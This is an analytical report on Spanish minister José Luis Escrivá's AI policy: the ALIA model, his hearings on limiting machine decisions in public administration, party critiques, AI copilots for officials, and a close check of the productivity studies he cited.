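At the December 2025 release, González Veracruz defended ALIA as "an open project, a continuous process" with regular improvements. The later versions partly support her. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA 40b instruct 2601* reports that the January 2026 version handles long texts better and has had some preliminary training in being helpful and safe. According to the center's *ALIA 40b instruct 2605*, the May version follows developers' instructions more closely and writes better summaries. But commercial developers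 are also improving their models, with far more money, so steady progress won't necessarily close the gap.

ALIA's use was still mostly experimental in mid-2026. At the launch, Sánchez had announced pilots of an internal chatbot for the Tax Agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure early. Seventeen months later, the Tax Agency was still exploring uses for ALIA, while the medical project, Cardiomentor, was adapting it for doctors. The government was testing about 19 other uses in the public sector, and some municipalities had assistants that helped residents with paperwork. This is a reasonable start for a model that could not follow instructions until December 2025, but it is far less than the general infrastructure for Spanish business that Escrivá had described.

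The work on co-official languages may turn out to be the more lasting benefit. By April 2026, the central government had given €3.4 million to the work on Galician, which had produced large text collections and open models, according to Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos "para seguir apoiando unha intelixencia artificial* (2026). The state secretary promised the research centre in Santiago that ALIA would continue, and asked Galicia's regional government to share the cost. ALIA's current phase was due to end that June, and the ministry was still working out what would follow.

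## What Escrivá said about regulating AI and using it in government

Besides funding AI, Escrivá wanted Spain to agree on which decisions machines may make. He raised this before the economy committee of Congress on 29 January 2024, and again two days later before the committee that deals with the civil service.

### Where machine decisions should end

Escrivá told the economy committee that society had to decide which decisions machines could make and which should be reserved for people. According to the transcript published by the Congreso de los Diputados, he wanted unions, employers, consumer associations and NGOs to take part in the debate and Parliament to settle it. He argued that the parties should set the limits together because AI would outlast many parliaments.

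Software handling an application for the minimum income could sort the papers, check the applicant's earnings, recommend a refusal, or refuse the application outright. Escrivá was asking at which of these steps a person has to take over, but he did not offer his own answer that day.

Escrivá's AI plan had six lines of work: supercomputing, data and text collections, talent, industrial applications, AI in the public sector, and "humanist" AI. The first five were about building AI or using more of it, and only the sixth dealt with limits. Under that heading, he said Spain had to agree on which uses to prohibit and which to treat as critical, within whatever margin European law left.

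That margin was fairly narrow, and smaller than Escrivá's question implied. Spain cannot take recruitment software off the AI Act's high-risk list, even if its parliament thinks the risk is small. But the Act leaves national lawmakers some important choices, such as whether police may use live facial recognition at all and whether to give workers more protection against AI that employers use. A government can also set stricter limits on its own offices' use of AI.

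On the same day, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's press release *Escrivá propone tres grandes consensos* (2024) announced a forum for the debate, in which civil society would seek agreement on the uses and limits of AI. Members of parliament were invited to join. This was a smaller role than Escrivá had given them in the hearing, where Parliament was to make the decision. The ministry did not give a date, a list of members or a procedure, and it is unclear whether the forum ever met.

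An International Advisory Council on AI followed in June 2024. Advisers can explain the technology to a minister, but they cannot agree to limits on it on society's behalf. AESIA was also meant to encourage public debate but had hardly any staff to organise one.

He seems to have made more progress with the industry. Newsbook's *Supercomputación, cloud y talento* (2024) reported that on 9 May, at a conference of the digital business association AMETIC, he said his ministry had worked "intensely" on the new strategy with Spain's whole AI and digital ecosystem. He still called for humanist AI at that event, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno invertirá 1500 millones en el desarrollo de inteligencia artificial*. But by then he had a finished spending plan to announce, while the agreement on limits had not moved beyond the January proposal.

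### What the parties objected to

Teslem Andala Ubbi, an engineer and deputy for Sumar, the left-wing alliance in the governing coalition, made the most specific criticism of the AI rules. She welcomed the AI Act but feared that it was too loose on biometric surveillance and workplace monitoring, and she asked for a Spanish law with stronger guarantees. Escrivá answered that an EU regulation applies directly and needs no national law to transpose it. This is correct, but it didn't address her point, because the Act lets member states set stricter rules in both areas.

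She also asked about copyright and about protecting minors. She mentioned Almendralejo, a town in Extremadura where boys had used AI in 2023 to make fake nude pictures of girls they knew. Escrivá did not address either subject that afternoon.

Mario Cortés, speaking for the conservative Partido Popular (PP), the main opposition party, said Escrivá was repeating announcements that Nadia Calviño and Carme Artigas had made years earlier, and that AESIA still existed mostly on paper. He also complained that European law required an independent supervisor, while the minister chose AESIA's head. Escrivá told him to check the text, because AESIA "does not have to be independent". He added that he had some sympathy for independent agencies, having run one.

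Both men overstated their cases. Escrivá was right about AESIA's legal form, but the agency is still supposed to act independently under the Act, and it is harder to believe that it will when a minister treats independence as optional.

The Catalan and Basque parties wanted a share of the power and the money. Pilar Calvo of Junts, a Catalan pro-independence party, suggested that regional bodies such as Catalonia's audiovisual council could help supervise AI. Escrivá called the design of regulators an open question. He could see the case for a specialised independent body in telecommunications and broadcasting, and perhaps in AI, but said he had no firm opinion.

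Idoia Sagastizabal of the Basque Nationalist Party (PNV) pointed out that a €1.1 billion programme for the language economy set aside only €7.5 million for digitising the co-official languages, including €2 million for Basque. Escrivá replied that comparable state spending on Spanish was about €20 million. He also said the aim was to add layers of Spain's own text to existing models, not to build models in Catalan or Basque. The existing models, he said, had learned mostly from the internet and sometimes had an English-speaking slant. Less than four months later, the cabinet approved a strategy under which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained a new model from scratch. Either the plan changed that spring or Escrivá had described only part of it.

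Fernández Hernández, a deputy for the right-wing party Vox, accused the government of debating AI while 36% of Spaniards lacked basic digital skills. He also thought any technology strategy longer than two years was useless because the technology would overtake it. Escrivá defended long-term planning, citing a large company whose investment in Aragon ran until 2030, although his own later AI strategy covered two years.

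Francesc-Marc Álvaro, of the Catalan left-wing party ERC, called the minister's programme a magnificent letter to the Three Kings, who bring Spanish children presents on 6 January, and regretted that it was already the end of the month. He later told Escrivá that the minister was a fan of "policies", but that relations between Madrid and the regions were a matter of "politics". The remark was about regional powers, but it also fits the debate on AI, because a trial can show whether software handles applications faster than officials do but not whether a machine should have the power to reject an applicant.

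### Which risks he named

On 29 January Escrivá spoke of bias, risky uses of AI that the authorities should watch, and uses they should prohibit. He explained only bias in any detail, and by it he meant mainly the shortage of Spanish data in the models. He also warned that digitalisation gives criminals more openings for cyberattacks, and promised a cybersecurity law.

He also discussed the environmental impact of data centres and said that nobody should put one, or a golf course, where there is no water. The PP returned to the subject when Escrivá appeared before a Senate committee on 7 March. According to a party press release (PP, 2024), its senator Javier Márquez was astonished that farmers faced limits on irrigation while data centres used millions of litres of water for cooling.

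Escrivá did not mention loss of human control over AI or catastrophic harm in the January hearing, and no deputy asked him about them. He may have mentioned them on other occasions. Spain had already signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, less than three weeks before he took office. In it, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

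His question about machine and human decisions doesn't cover this danger. It rests on the assumption that people can set limits on what machines decide and that the machines will keep to them. That is reasonable for a benefits office that buys software to sort documents. People who worry about loss of control doubt that it will hold for much more capable systems, so in their view an agreement on which decisions to delegate wouldn't solve the harder problem of keeping those systems within the limits.

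### An assistant for officials

Escrivá's case for AI in government began with calls he had listened to and online exchanges he had read as social security minister. People asked about public services in everyday words, and officials answered in the language of the rules. On 31 January he compared these exchanges to a game of broken telephone, according to the Congreso de los Diputados transcript.

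Escrivá proposed two tools. The first, already in an experimental stage, was a program that suggests clearer wording while an official writes. The second was an AI "copilot", trained on the differences between official and everyday language, that would help officials understand questions and find answers. If a widow writes that her husband has died and she doesn't know what to do about the money, the copilot could identify this as a question about a survivor's pension, find the conditions and draft a reply for the official to check.

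The slides for his earlier hearing, *Comparecencia de Líneas Generales* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2024), listed further uses. AI could classify incoming documents, remove names from court papers before publication, and summarise anonymised patient records for family doctors or emergency staff. The slides also proposed a public-sector AI sandbox, separate from the one for companies. Its projects would include training plans for public employees and a system to detect and prevent disease.

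Escrivá noted that the state already held the data for such pilots, and he saw them as a way to find out where the limits should be. This is probably the best part of his argument, because people find it hard to say in the abstract what a machine may decide, and much easier once they have watched one misread an application. The drawback is that citizens can't switch to another tax office the way customers can often leave a company whose chatbot they dislike.

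Upcoming retirements were also a practical reason to hurry. Escrivá told the committee that 60% of public employees would retire within ten years. He wanted AI to take over repetitive work so that the remaining staff could concentrate on tasks that need judgement.

Mikel Legarda of the PNV asked whether the government would now make open algorithms the general rule. He said that algorithms can be biased even when nobody intends it, and that people do not always supervise the decisions computers make about citizens. Someone who wants to challenge such a decision may need to know how the algorithm works. But one ministry had chosen in the previous parliament to keep its algorithms closed, and the security systems that estimate risks to individuals were closed too.

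Escrivá's examples were AI assistants, which leave the decision to an official. That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. An official with 80 cases to clear may accept whatever the copilot suggests. And if the copilot wrongly indicates that a woman doesn't qualify for a benefit, she may never apply, so she would have no formal decision to appeal.

Openness would help most with simpler systems, such as a formula that scores applications, because a lawyer can read the formula and find any errors. A language model's code alone reveals little about why the model gave a particular answer. Publishing test results, such as how often the model misinforms people who write poor Spanish, would be more useful.

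Other deputies doubted that the administration could deliver. The PP's González Bella recalled that Escrivá had promised that digitalisation would improve social security offices, and that three unions had later called the result a "hostile administration". Rivera Arias of Sumar stressed that many people, especially in rural areas, still needed to see an official in person. In his opening speech, Escrivá had promised to end compulsory appointments and let citizens choose how to contact the state, so nobody would have to use a chatbot.

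The best-known pilots, the Tax Agency's chatbot and the heart failure tool for family doctors, came under his successor. Both follow Escrivá's pattern of a machine that helps a professional, but little has been learned from them so far about where the limits should lie.

### How strong were his productivity figures?

Escrivá cited three studies in his slides as evidence that AI raises productivity. He trusted them as randomised controlled trials, in which people are randomly chosen to get the tool.

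In a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, which covered 5,179 customer service agents, those with an AI assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour. The company introduced the assistant in stages, and the researchers compared agents who had it with those who did not have it yet. This is a respectable method, but the study was not mainly a randomised trial, the method Escrivá praised. The gains went mostly to inexperienced agents, which would have helped his case, because a civil service that replaces most of its staff in a decade will have many beginners.

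According to the slides, 444 professionals who used ChatGPT in an MIT experiment also became 37% more productive and took 80% less time. These figures can't both be right, because someone who does the same work in 80% less time produces five times as much per hour, a rise of 400%. The 80% is probably a misreading. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who ran the experiment, reported that the time fell by 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), which corresponded to a cut of a bit over a third. The Socialist spokesman Rojo Blas repeated the 80% figure to the committee as a proven result.

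The last of the three was a Harvard Business School experiment with 758 consultants. Those who used AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Escrivá's slide left out that, on a task the researchers expected to be beyond the model, consultants who used AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. This finding is more important for a public office, since an official with an unusual case may not notice that the copilot can't handle it reliably.

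He was less precise about AI's effect on the whole economy. According to the slides, AI could add half a percentage point to GDP growth in five years. In the press release, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública put the gain at up to half a point of GDP over the next five years. If the figure in the slides is annual, GDP would end up about 2.5% higher, five times the maximum in the press release. Neither document includes a source for the estimate.

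Escrivá was also less strict about evidence when he defended his own government. He explained to the Vox deputy that nobody can tell what a policy achieves without a control group. Later in the same hearing, Cortés asked to see results from the European recovery money, and Escrivá told him that serious evaluation takes years. Germany, he said, was only now finishing its assessment of labour reforms from 2003 to 2005. Cortés objected that €20 billion would be gone by then. Escrivá answered that Spain's technology sectors had added 300,000 jobs since the pandemic, and asked whether this could have happened if the money had been badly spent. The jobs could have been added even so, because companies were hiring programmers in many countries.

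### After he left

Escrivá's successor, Óscar López, told a committee on 16 October 2024 that he would pursue the three aims Escrivá had outlined there, including promoting AI and its ethical use, according to the Congreso de los Diputados. His ministry's AI bill was the closest Spain came to giving Parliament the decision Escrivá had wanted it to make.

If the bill had passed, Escrivá, as governor of the Bank of Spain, would have had to judge in practice how far banks could automate loan decisions. It is unclear whether his emphasis on AI changed in his new post.
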